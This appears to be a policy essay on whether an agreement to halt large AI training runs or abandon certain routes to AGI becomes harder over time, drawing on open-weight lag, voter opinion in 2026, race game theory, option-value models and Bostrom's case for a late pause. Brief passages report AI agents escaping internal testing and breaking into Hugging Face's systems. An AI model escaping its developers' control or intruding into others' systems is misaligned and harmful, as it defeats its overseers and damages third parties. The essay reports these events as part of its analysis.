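If governments waited for a clearly dangerous model before imposing a halt, they would have to act before somebody released a comparable one for download. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

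The real gap may be longer. In *How far behind are open models?*, downloadable models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. Raschka notes that companies may also reach a given level before they release anything. Even so, a government that waited for proof would have between three months and a year to act, perhaps less if the company took time to discover what its model could do.

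The same figures suggest that one country could achieve little alone. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They thought a joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### When AI does the research

The ban on research assumes that progress depends on a limited number of skilled people. AI companies are trying to end that dependence. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had risen from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves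 models to users.

These are success rates on the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, so they don't mean that AI does a third of OpenAI's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI said humans were still central to AI development. But the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, which suggests that they found the agents useful.

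Faster research would shorten the time that any limit on computing stays effective. If agents doubled the pace, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 9 each year instead of 3, and sixteen chips could do the work in three months after about 11 months of progress instead of 23. Agents would also make the research ban harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what a large team is working on, but a few people directing thousands of agents would be much easier to overlook. Inspectors would then have to know in much more detail what the chips at each site were being used for, including when they were only running existing models.

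Some researchers expect a feedback loop in which better AI produces still better AI at increasing speed. If efficiency more than doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, progress can accelerate without extra chips. Published estimates disagree on whether this condition holds. The writer in Epoch AI's newsletter became more doubtful about such a feedback loop after reviewing the evidence, because many past improvements seem to have helped only when companies trained larger models. A halt would hold back those improvements, which is a reason to start it before agents can do most of the research.

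### The price of stopping

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would have major drawbacks. People would lose benefits from more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and investors would lose money. Epoch AI estimated that companies were on course to spend almost $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026. Much of that spending makes sense only if AI keeps improving. The chips would still have some value, though. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers, and could continue to do so. The other half went on research and training, most of which the agreement would restrict or stop.

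Scher and colleagues reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10 per cent, and that no other industry is allowed to take risks nearly that large. On those numbers, the argument is strong even if the agreement would probably fail. A plan with a one in five chance of preventing a 10 per cent risk would cut it by two percentage points, which is far more risk than regulators accept from a nuclear reactor. The argument is weaker for someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand. The calculation should also include the chance that an attack on a suspected facility starts a war, which they do not estimate.

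A shorter halt would be less disruptive, and some companies hope that AI will soon solve the safety problem. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but could still be too short. They doubt that early AGI would be both capable enough to do the safety research and trustworthy enough for people to rely on the results. OpenAI's figures make the doubt about capability weaker than it was in 2025. They don't address the doubt about trustworthiness, which is more serious because people would have to judge safety research that they might not fully understand.

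### Surveillance and the abuse of power

A government that enforced the agreement would know where the chips were, approve training runs and keep track of thousands of researchers. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but consider the alternative worse. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, making their use public and sharing control among countries. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports of sensitive technology.

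This is a fair comparison if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would live under the controls for a long time before getting the benefit. How intrusive the controls have to be also depends on when they start. At today's efficiency, a limit of 16 chips affects companies, universities and some wealthy enthusiasts. After several more years of improvements in training efficiency, a limit that gave the same protection would affect ordinary households. People who dislike surveillance therefore have a reason to prefer an early agreement to a late one, although they may reasonably prefer none at all.

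### Waiting for political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a plan. When they published the paper again in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will did not exist. MIRI answers that policies often lack political will until they suddenly gain it, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

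Relying on a crisis to persuade governments to stop is risky because the crisis may come too late. If it were a disaster caused by a very capable model, for example, the model would already exist, and a limit on training alone would no longer be enough. A treaty drafted in advance would save some time, but it would need new limits if training had become much cheaper by then.

MIRI suggests reaching a halt in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips and research. They would then set up direct communication between officials and warn each other before major training runs. Binding limits would follow once inspectors had tested their methods.

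The early stages need much less political will, and some would be useful even without the full agreement. A register of chips, for instance, would also help governments enforce Aguirre's cap on computing power. Starting the register would be easiest soon, while officials would have about 60 million H100-equivalents to trace. If the total triples again in 2027, they will have 180 million.

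## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A halt to large training runs becomes harder to enforce as the world's stock of AI chips grows. A ban on MIRVs became harder even though only two governments ever had to agree to it. The table compares these two measures with the other five.

| Measure | What people would give up | Who would have to agree | Alternative | What makes it harder | Gradual or sudden | Result so far |
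|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving light-water reactors | Plants, suppliers and experience | Utilities and governments in many countries | Gas-cooled and heavy-water designs | Learning from each new plant | Gradual | Light water dominates, though Canada built heavy-water reactors |
| Giving up LLM agents | Products and expected profits | Leading developers and their governments | Limited tools; Scientist AI is unfinished | Investment, competition, downloaded models | Gradual | No switch |
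| Leaving brain-like AGI alone | Hopes of a very valuable product | A few groups and many neuroscientists | LLMs, if they prove good enough | Discovery of the brain's learning method | Sudden, if Byrnes is right | No agreement |
| Not making mirror bacteria | A distant research goal | A few groups and their funders | Chemical methods | Related research, then the first organism | Gradual, then sudden | Almost everyone interested agreed to stop, but few rules bind them |
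| Keeping AI reasoning readable | Possible gains in performance | A few leading developers | The present method | More capable models, or a rival that switches | Gradual so far | No joint commitment, and readability is falling |
| Banning MIRVs | A new weapon | Two governments | Single-warhead missiles | Flight tests | One step, over about two years | Both sides deployed them |
| Halting large training runs | More capable AI and the profits from it | The United States and China, then nearly every country | Existing models and specialised systems | Cheaper training, more chips, AI that does research | Gradual but fast | No agreement |

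### Why the measures become harder

In four of the seven cases, part of the difficulty comes from people who do not want to defeat the agreement: biologists building synthetic cells, neuroscientists studying how the brain learns, and AI developers who want better text prediction or cheaper training. If the agreement also covered their work, many more people would have to give up something useful.

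Money explains the difficulty in only some of the cases. It is the main obstacle to giving up LLM agents and a large one to halting training, but MIRVs were cheap and brain-like AGI has no customers. The measures in those two cases depend instead on a successful series of tests and the discovery of a learning method, respectively. Nobody can reverse either event, even with money, because engineers would still know a design that works.

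Only the MIRV case had a deadline that officials knew in advance. Nobody knows when someone will discover how the cortex learns, or when sixteen chips will be enough to train a dangerous model.

The agreement on mirror bacteria is the one clear success, but it is hard to learn from because so much favoured it. Few groups were involved, the reward was distant, chemists had a substitute, and the scientists came to agree about the danger. The other cases help to separate these conditions. MIRVs also involved few parties, but that was not enough to produce an agreement. Companies would give up little by promising today to keep reasoning readable, but that has not been enough either. Brain-like AGI has no product to withdraw, but the people leading the best-funded project don't share Byrnes's fears. This suggests that agreement about the danger, at least among those who would do the work, matters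 most. Seven cases are too few to prove this, and because all seven concern measures that somebody expected to become harder, they cannot show how often measures become easier.

### Expectations from 2019

In 2019, people worried about AGI were already debating whether an agreement not to build it would become easier or harder with time. It could become harder because computing was getting cheaper and more well-funded teams would enter the field. It could become easier if more people accepted that AGI was dangerous, if governments got better at monitoring anyone who tried to build it, or if better security let a company hold back a finished system without fearing that a rival would steal it.

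Cheaper computing has had a smaller effect at the frontier than this suggests. It has helped followers catch up within months, but the most capable models have needed larger training runs, which few companies can afford. Ownership of AI computing power became more concentrated between 2024 and 2025.

The number of leading developers has clearly grown. In 2019 it looked like DeepMind would probably be the one to build AGI if anyone did soon. In July 2026 one edition of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered new models from three of DeepMind's rivals. Anthropic and several Chinese companies were also competing.

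Governments now learn more about what companies have built, but the models themselves have become harder to test and monitor. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it, and that officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models. Companies have been slower to open up to each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

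The hope for better security looks weakest. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had escaped from internal testing. In 2019 people worried mainly that outsiders would steal a finished system, but a company that holds one back must now also stop it from escaping on its own.

Safety research has made it easier to write agreements with measurable limits, such as a minimum score for how readable a model's reasoning is. Earlier requests to wait until AGI was "safe" gave developers no test to pass. Companies would know what a measurable limit requires, though they may still refuse it.

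### How opinion changed in 2026

Acceptance of the risk has changed more than anything else on the 2019 list. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post got more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, got 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about a million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

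Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, responded by calling the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. The heads of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown, which drew more attention to the subject, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*.

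Coxon's argument was not new, so something else must explain the response. Lichtenberg points to data centres, which polls show Americans turned against in February and March 2026, largely over electricity bills. This gave Coxon an audience that already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of people who saw the post is no evidence that Coxon was right. The attention could also fade as quickly as it grew.

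Polls suggest that the concern is broad. In late September the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly (76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans), and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). President Donald Trump has given that competition as a reason not to slow down.

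The figures vary by poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another in which more than half opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to answer this way. Someone who wants slower progress may still object to losing an AI product they use at work, and someone who opposes a data centre nearby may not mind one in another state.

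Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Hashim argues that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. He predicted that Congress would pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim's forecast doesn't depend on how much AI influenced the vote, because the new majority had already made AI a priority.

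Trump could still veto a bill. Early counts suggested that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if everyone voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, partly because AI companies are likely to soften their opposition.

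The technology columnist Casey Newton is more cautious. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises his comparison with social media. Americans became angry about social media after 2016, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation. That precedent shows that public anger can last for years and achieve little. However, the heads of some AI companies are now asking to be slowed down, which social media companies were not doing.

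### What the industry stands to lose

The companies' financial stake grew during the same months, most visibly through Anthropic's record share sale. The day before the sale, a public statement criticised the company for taking severe risks with AI. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

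The stake also affects the people best placed to give a warning. Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he left two months before he would have fully owned any shares. Employees who stay and call for a slowdown may be arguing for something that would lower the value of their own savings. Even so, in July, after the escapes from testing, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

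A large stake gives an industry a reason to resist but doesn't guarantee success. Hashim notes that Leading the Future, the industry's campaign group, lost the only competitive race it entered in the midterms. Voters also passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expected AI spending to remain strong in 2027.

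### Does restraint need everyone's consent?

Some people think restraint was never possible, so it is pointless to debate whether agreement is getting easier. They argue that building something valuable takes only enough willing people, while leaving it unbuilt requires everyone to refrain. If one company stops, another gains an advantage. If a country stops all its companies, a rival country benefits, and if every government signs a treaty, a criminal group can ignore it. The reward for breaking the agreement also grows as more parties keep it.

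Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, answered arguments of this kind in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She points out that people often forgo or slow down valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even though they made no explicit agreement to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

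Coordination doesn't always require a treaty. People may refrain from something because each sees that it is bad for them, or because they fear disapproval. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would slow progress considerably. The events of September 2026 partly test this guess, and the early result is discouraging. Several leaders called for a slowdown, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month. The leaders apparently wanted governments to slow everyone down together.

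Grace's list is better evidence that some technologies can be restrained than that AGI can be. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, whereas a company that built a controllable AGI could sell its services. MIRVs are a closer comparison because they gave an advantage to whoever had them, and restraint failed there.

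### When a race is worth running

Whether a rival's progress is a reason to race depends on how dangerous the prize is. Grace shows this with a game between two players, here called countries. Building AGI costs a country 1 point. If either country builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything, worth 10 points each. If they survive and only one has built, it takes 10 points from the other. The average results for the first country are:

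| | The rival builds | The rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **It builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **It refrains** | −10 | 0 |

The first country does best by copying its rival. If the rival builds, building loses 6 points while refraining loses 10, but if the rival refrains, refraining is better. Two countries that trusted each other to refrain would therefore have no reason to break the agreement. The last step of the argument against restraint, that cheating is always the better choice, fails here.

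The same rules give a result for any chance of disaster, p. A country that builds alone can expect

−1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p,

which is more than zero only when p is below 45 per cent. Below that level, each country builds whatever the other does. Above 90 per cent, neither builds in any circumstances. In between, each wants to match the other.

Grace stresses that these numbers are invented. One that matters a great deal is the payoff for extinction, which the game treats as no worse than defeat by a rival. If extinction were ten times as bad, building alone would yield 9 − 110p and would stop being worthwhile once the risk passed about 8 per cent. In a survey that Grace cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. That range includes the threshold, so reasonable people could disagree about which game describes their situation.

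Disagreement about the risk can itself cause a race. Suppose one government puts the risk at 5 per cent and another at 20. The first will build AGI whatever the other does. The second would prefer that nobody did, but will build it too once it sees the first doing so. So one sceptic with enough computing power can start the race, and the more groups that can build AGI, the more likely one of them is to be a sceptic. The claim that restraint needs everyone is therefore partly true, although "everyone" means only those able to build AGI.

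*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the parties will not agree in time. Overfishing becomes easier to stop once people can see from the damage that cooperation is worthwhile, but with AGI there may be no visible damage until it is too late. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against this, since people saw models escape and many changed their minds before any catastrophe. But those incidents did limited harm, and the US president has not yet accepted a slowdown.

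Grace also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AGI and says restraint by the leading groups would only postpone the problem. He estimates that five other groups could destroy the world within two years of the first. Grace replies that two years would be worth having, because safety research continues and politics can change quickly. Events in the autumn of 2026 support her point about politics. In a passage she quotes, Byrnes predicted that attempts to slow AGI research through regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses like research, and that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies. Polls and the employees' letter are now evidence against much of this prediction, although no law has yet tested whether regulation can slow the research.

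### The will to act and the means to act

People may become more willing to restrict a technology while the restriction becomes less likely to work. In terms of feasibility, F(e, t), they are prepared to make more effort e, but the chance that any given effort succeeds falls with time t. This happened with MIRVs, where American engineers had already learned most of what they needed from the tests by the time the Senate voted for a halt in 1970.

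The growth of concern about AI in 2026 helps some measures more than others. Public support makes it easier to pass a law that requires government approval for the most powerful new models, and such a law can still work because only a few companies can train them. More support would do much less for an attempt to recall downloaded models, since nobody knows where all the copies are. A limit on small clusters of chips falls between these two. Voters might accept it more readily than in 2025, but because training is cheaper, the same limit now prevents less.

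Strong public feeling can also produce measures that make AI development harder to control. Many voters dislike data centres because of their electricity use, and a local ban addresses that complaint. But Newton warns that AI companies can build in other states or countries. If a moratorium moved new data centres to countries outside a future agreement, American inspectors could count fewer of the world's chips.

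## How to judge whether an intervention can wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should work on threats to humanity's survival that may be decades away. He found one general reason to leave the work until later and four reasons to do some of it early.

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that a different kind mattered more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. An agreement about routes to AGI can fail in the same way. Nobody in 2014 could have agreed to avoid today's LLMs, because researchers had not yet invented the transformer. Researchers might instead have agreed to avoid a different route and put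 more effort into the one that now worries them.

Course setting, self-improvement and growth are three reasons to start early. Research into which AGI route is safer can set the course, and it is worth more before companies commit to a route, because changing direction later wastes more effort. Self-improvement, meaning a lasting gain in skill or influence, is useful for longer if it comes early. For a change of route, it could mean training inspectors. Growth means work that leads to more work later. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting might yield a hundred hours in later years. A neuroscientist who decides against research on brain-like AGI may similarly persuade students and colleagues to do the same. But the rival route is growing too, and its supporters have far more money for recruiting.

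Serial depth applies to jobs whose stages must follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure of this reason in 2014, but he gave a good example in a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, and somebody eventually suggested sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time. If inspecting AI data centres needs ideas of this kind, governments cannot make up for a late start just by hiring more people.

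Ord concluded that early work should mostly build general resources and find the right direction, and that most research on specific dangers should come later. He thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done too early. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. In *Broad timelines* (2026), Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, so the expected date has barely moved even though about half the time has passed. Nearsightedness is now a weaker reason to put off decisions about LLM agents, which researchers can study directly, but it is still a strong reason to put off decisions about brain-like AGI, which nobody has built.

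### A simple model

A small model shows how these reasons trade off against one another. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a group suspects that one route to AGI is worse than another. The group can seek an agreement to leave the route now, or wait until it learns the truth. Let

- q be the chance that the route is worse,
- B the gain from leaving it if it is worse,
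- C the loss from leaving it if it is not,
- F0 the chance that an agreement succeeds now, and
- F1 the chance that it succeeds after the group learns the truth.

A group that acts now may abandon a perfectly good route, so acting now is worth

F0[qB − (1 − q)C].

A group that waits will act only if the route really is worse, so waiting is worth

F1qB.

With q = 0.3, B = 100 and C = 20, acting now is worth 16 × F0 and waiting is worth 30 × F1. Acting now is better only if F1 is below 16/30, or about 53 per cent, of F0. Other numbers give very different answers:

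| Chance the route is worse (q) | Gain if it is (B) | Loss if it is not (C) | Acting now is better if F1 is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 53% of F0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 80% of F0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 20 | Never better |
| 0.3 | 100 | 5 | 88% of F0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 50 | Never better |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 | 82% of F0 |

The last row shows why people who fear extinction want to act on a mere suspicion. It also shows that choosing a large enough B can justify almost any early action, so a case that depends on B alone deserves some distrust.

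The model can also be used to work out how long a group can wait for evidence. If feasibility falls by 20 per cent a year, F1 takes about 2.8 years to drop to 53 per cent of F0, so the group in the first row should wait for evidence due in two years but not for evidence due in four. The group could wait 12 years if feasibility fell by only 5 per cent a year, but only 11 months if it halved every year. If growing public concern made an agreement easier, so that F1 was higher than F0, waiting would always be better. But the model leaves out any harm the route does in the meantime, and that harm is a reason to act sooner.

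### What later knowledge is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a similar choice: whether to develop wild land or preserve it for now. People who preserve the land can still build on it if they find it has little value as wilderness, but people who build on it cannot restore it if they later find it was precious. A planner who ignores the chance of learning more will therefore undervalue preservation. Economists call the value this planner leaves out quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

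The same reasoning can favor acting early, because sometimes people cannot undo a failure to act. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) uses the example of a polluted lake. Sewage feeds algae, which drive out the trout. Even if the water later becomes clean, another species may have taken the trout's place. If people clean up early, they can always resume polluting if they learn that the lake was never in danger, but if they wait, it may be too late to clean up.

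Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if not acting in it means that acting later would never be worthwhile, whatever people learned. Information that arrives afterwards has no economic value, because nobody can use it. In the model above, this happens when F1 is zero. In that case, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting at once. The months before the American MIRV tests were close to a critical period for a ban that satellites could verify.

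It is harder to judge whether an intervention can wait when the option is lost gradually. Fisher and Hanemann show that if the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, the prospect of learning more can favour either acting now or waiting. LLM agents are probably a case of this kind, since each year of investment makes them harder to give up but no single year makes the choice irreversible.

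Whether to wait also depends on whether people would still learn about the danger if they acted. Fisher and Hanemann mostly assume that people learn either way, but note that the case for control is weaker if they can learn only by letting the pollution continue. Much of what people know about the risks of AI agents comes from incidents in 2026, which an agreement in 2020 would have prevented. Intervening can also be irreversible, since a company that disbands a research team or scraps specialised equipment cannot easily get it back. Early agreements are therefore easier to justify when people can cancel them with little loss. If a group could reverse a mistaken agreement before it did much damage, C might be 5 instead of 20, and acting now would be better unless F1 was at least 88 per cent of F0.

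### Poor evidence and second attempts

So far the model assumes that a group that waits will learn the truth. Suppose instead that it gets a test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The group will sometimes keep a bad route and sometimes leave a good one. With the original numbers, waiting is now worth

F1[0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 14] = 21.2 × F1.

Acting now is therefore better whenever F1 is below about 75 per cent of F0, up from 53 per cent. An uninformative test would raise the threshold to 100 per cent. Ord doubts that the uncertainty about when AI will transform the world will clear up before it happens. If the same is true of the uncertainty about which route is dangerous, a group that waits will get either poor evidence or good evidence only when F1 is close to zero.

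The model also allows only one attempt. Suppose F0 is 40 per cent and F1 is 30 per cent. With a single attempt, acting now is worth 6.4 and waiting is worth 9, so the group should wait. But suppose it can try now and, if that fails, try again when it knows more. Trying now is then worth

6.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 30 = 11.8,

which beats waiting. This holds only if the early failure does not spoil the later attempt. If it cut the later chance of success from 30 per cent to 10, trying now would be worth 8.2, and the group should save its effort. The break-even point is about 14 per cent.

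Much of the dispute about early action is over how it affects later attempts. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Katja Grace argues that doing something once makes it much easier to do again, and that an early pause would create the machinery for a later one. One reader replied that the Covid-19 measures of 2020 may have made people less willing to accept such measures in future. Another replied that governments also learned from the pandemic how to develop and distribute vaccines quickly. Both effects are plausible for AI. An early agreement would probably help the next attempt if inspectors learned their job from it, and would probably hurt it if people lost their jobs for no visible benefit.

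### Bostrom's case for stopping late

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives them a longer expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

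1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait for AI to become safer. Each year of waiting costs the average person a 2.5 per cent chance of dying from something else. If safety research reduces the AI risk by a tenth every year, waiting gains more than it costs until that risk falls to about 19 per cent. The best delays in Bostrom's basic model, assuming that AGI is ready to launch today, include these:

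| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting longer achieves little.

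Bostrom then argues that a delay does the most good after AGI is built but before it is widely used. Researchers could test the real system, instead of only weaker ones, and use it to help with their work, so safety should improve quickly for a while. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 5 per cent a year before AGI, then at 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year. Those 16 months would cut the risk by nearly half, which would take almost 13 years at the earlier rate. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before using it widely. In that scenario, the best pause is about nine months if the risk today is 20 per cent, and 16 months if it is 50 per cent.

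*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also lists ways an early pause could backfire. If a pause comes before any danger is visible, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. Research may move to less careful developers or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous jump when the pause ends. A short pause may turn into a permanent ban.

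The AI researcher Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism of this kind abhorrent in present circumstances. The results of Bostrom's paper depend heavily on what it counts. As Bostrom acknowledges, it leaves out everyone who might be born later, and they would never live if humanity went extinct. It also adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. By the same arithmetic, killing 97 per cent of people would be acceptable if the other 3 per cent then lived for 1,400 years. Small changes in people's preferences also affect the results. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the basic model recommends launching at once, but if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before it, the best delay is 29 years.

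None of these objections affects the claim that research is most productive when the real system exists. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made a similar claim before Bostrom, guessing that a year of safety research with AI assistants might be worth five to ten years without them. If so, a pause near the end would be a better bet than an equally long pause now, as long as its chance of success was more than a tenth to a fifth of the earlier pause's.

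### Whether a late pause would happen

Bostrom concedes that the models treat timing as if someone could choose it. In practice nobody controls the date, and the pause that would do the most good may be the least feasible. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives several reasons to expect this. AI that can do most jobs will be extremely valuable, so companies will lobby harder against stopping. AI that speeds up safety research will also speed up research on more powerful AI, probably by more, because progress there is easier to measure. Secret research will be harder to catch once one person with a good model can replace a team. The leading company will have to choose between a certain loss if it stops and a possible disaster if it continues, and Dickens does not trust it to choose rationally.

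Dickens allows one important exception. If AI takes people's jobs, voters may become angry enough to outweigh the companies' interest in continuing. The US government also showed in 2026 that it could quickly restrict the release of new models. But a company can keep developing a model it isn't allowed to release, and persuading China to accept inspections would take longer than giving orders to a few American companies.

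Dickens's reasons are convincing when governments have to organise a pause from nothing at the last moment, but weaker if inspectors and agreed procedures already exist. A late pause may therefore be worth aiming for, but only if people start preparing well in advance. MIRI's other reasons against waiting, such as the falling cost of training, also support preparing early.

Bostrom's argument also applies better to a pause than to a change of route. During a pause, researchers can study the system they are about to use. If they abandon that system for a different kind of AI, much of what they learned will be of little use. AI assistants could help design the replacement, but by then companies will have invested even more in the existing route. Bostrom's case should carry a lot of weight for someone who thinks LLM agents are dangerous but fixable, and much less for someone who thinks they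 are the wrong kind of system.

### Planning for early and late AGI

How long it is worth preparing depends on when AGI arrives. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, Forethought, 2026) questions whether safety work should concentrate on the possibility that AGI arrives very soon, as some people argue it should because few others are preparing for that and the danger would be greatest. The paper compares how much good the same effort would do if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

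For work meant to stop AI from taking over, they multiply two things:

reduction in the chance of a takeover × value of the future if no takeover happens.

People usually consider only how much an intervention reduces the risk, but its benefit also depends on how much the future would be worth if the risk is avoided. MacAskill and Taylor think this value is highest if AI automates research in 2035. If that happens by 2027, a few people are more likely to seize power, and if it happens in 2045, authoritarian governments are more likely to lead the technology. Taylor estimates that the future would be worth 29 per cent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and MacAskill estimates 54 per cent. By these estimates, work aimed at 2027 must reduce the risk by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to do the same good.

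They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this standard. Donors probably do not, because new projects could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars by 2027. For work on problems other than a takeover, they tentatively favour scenarios more than ten years away. They admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so their method is more useful than their figures.

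An international agreement about AGI routes needs negotiators, inspectors and a workable alternative, so it is valuable mainly if AGI comes later. If AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, only measures already drafted are likely to matter.

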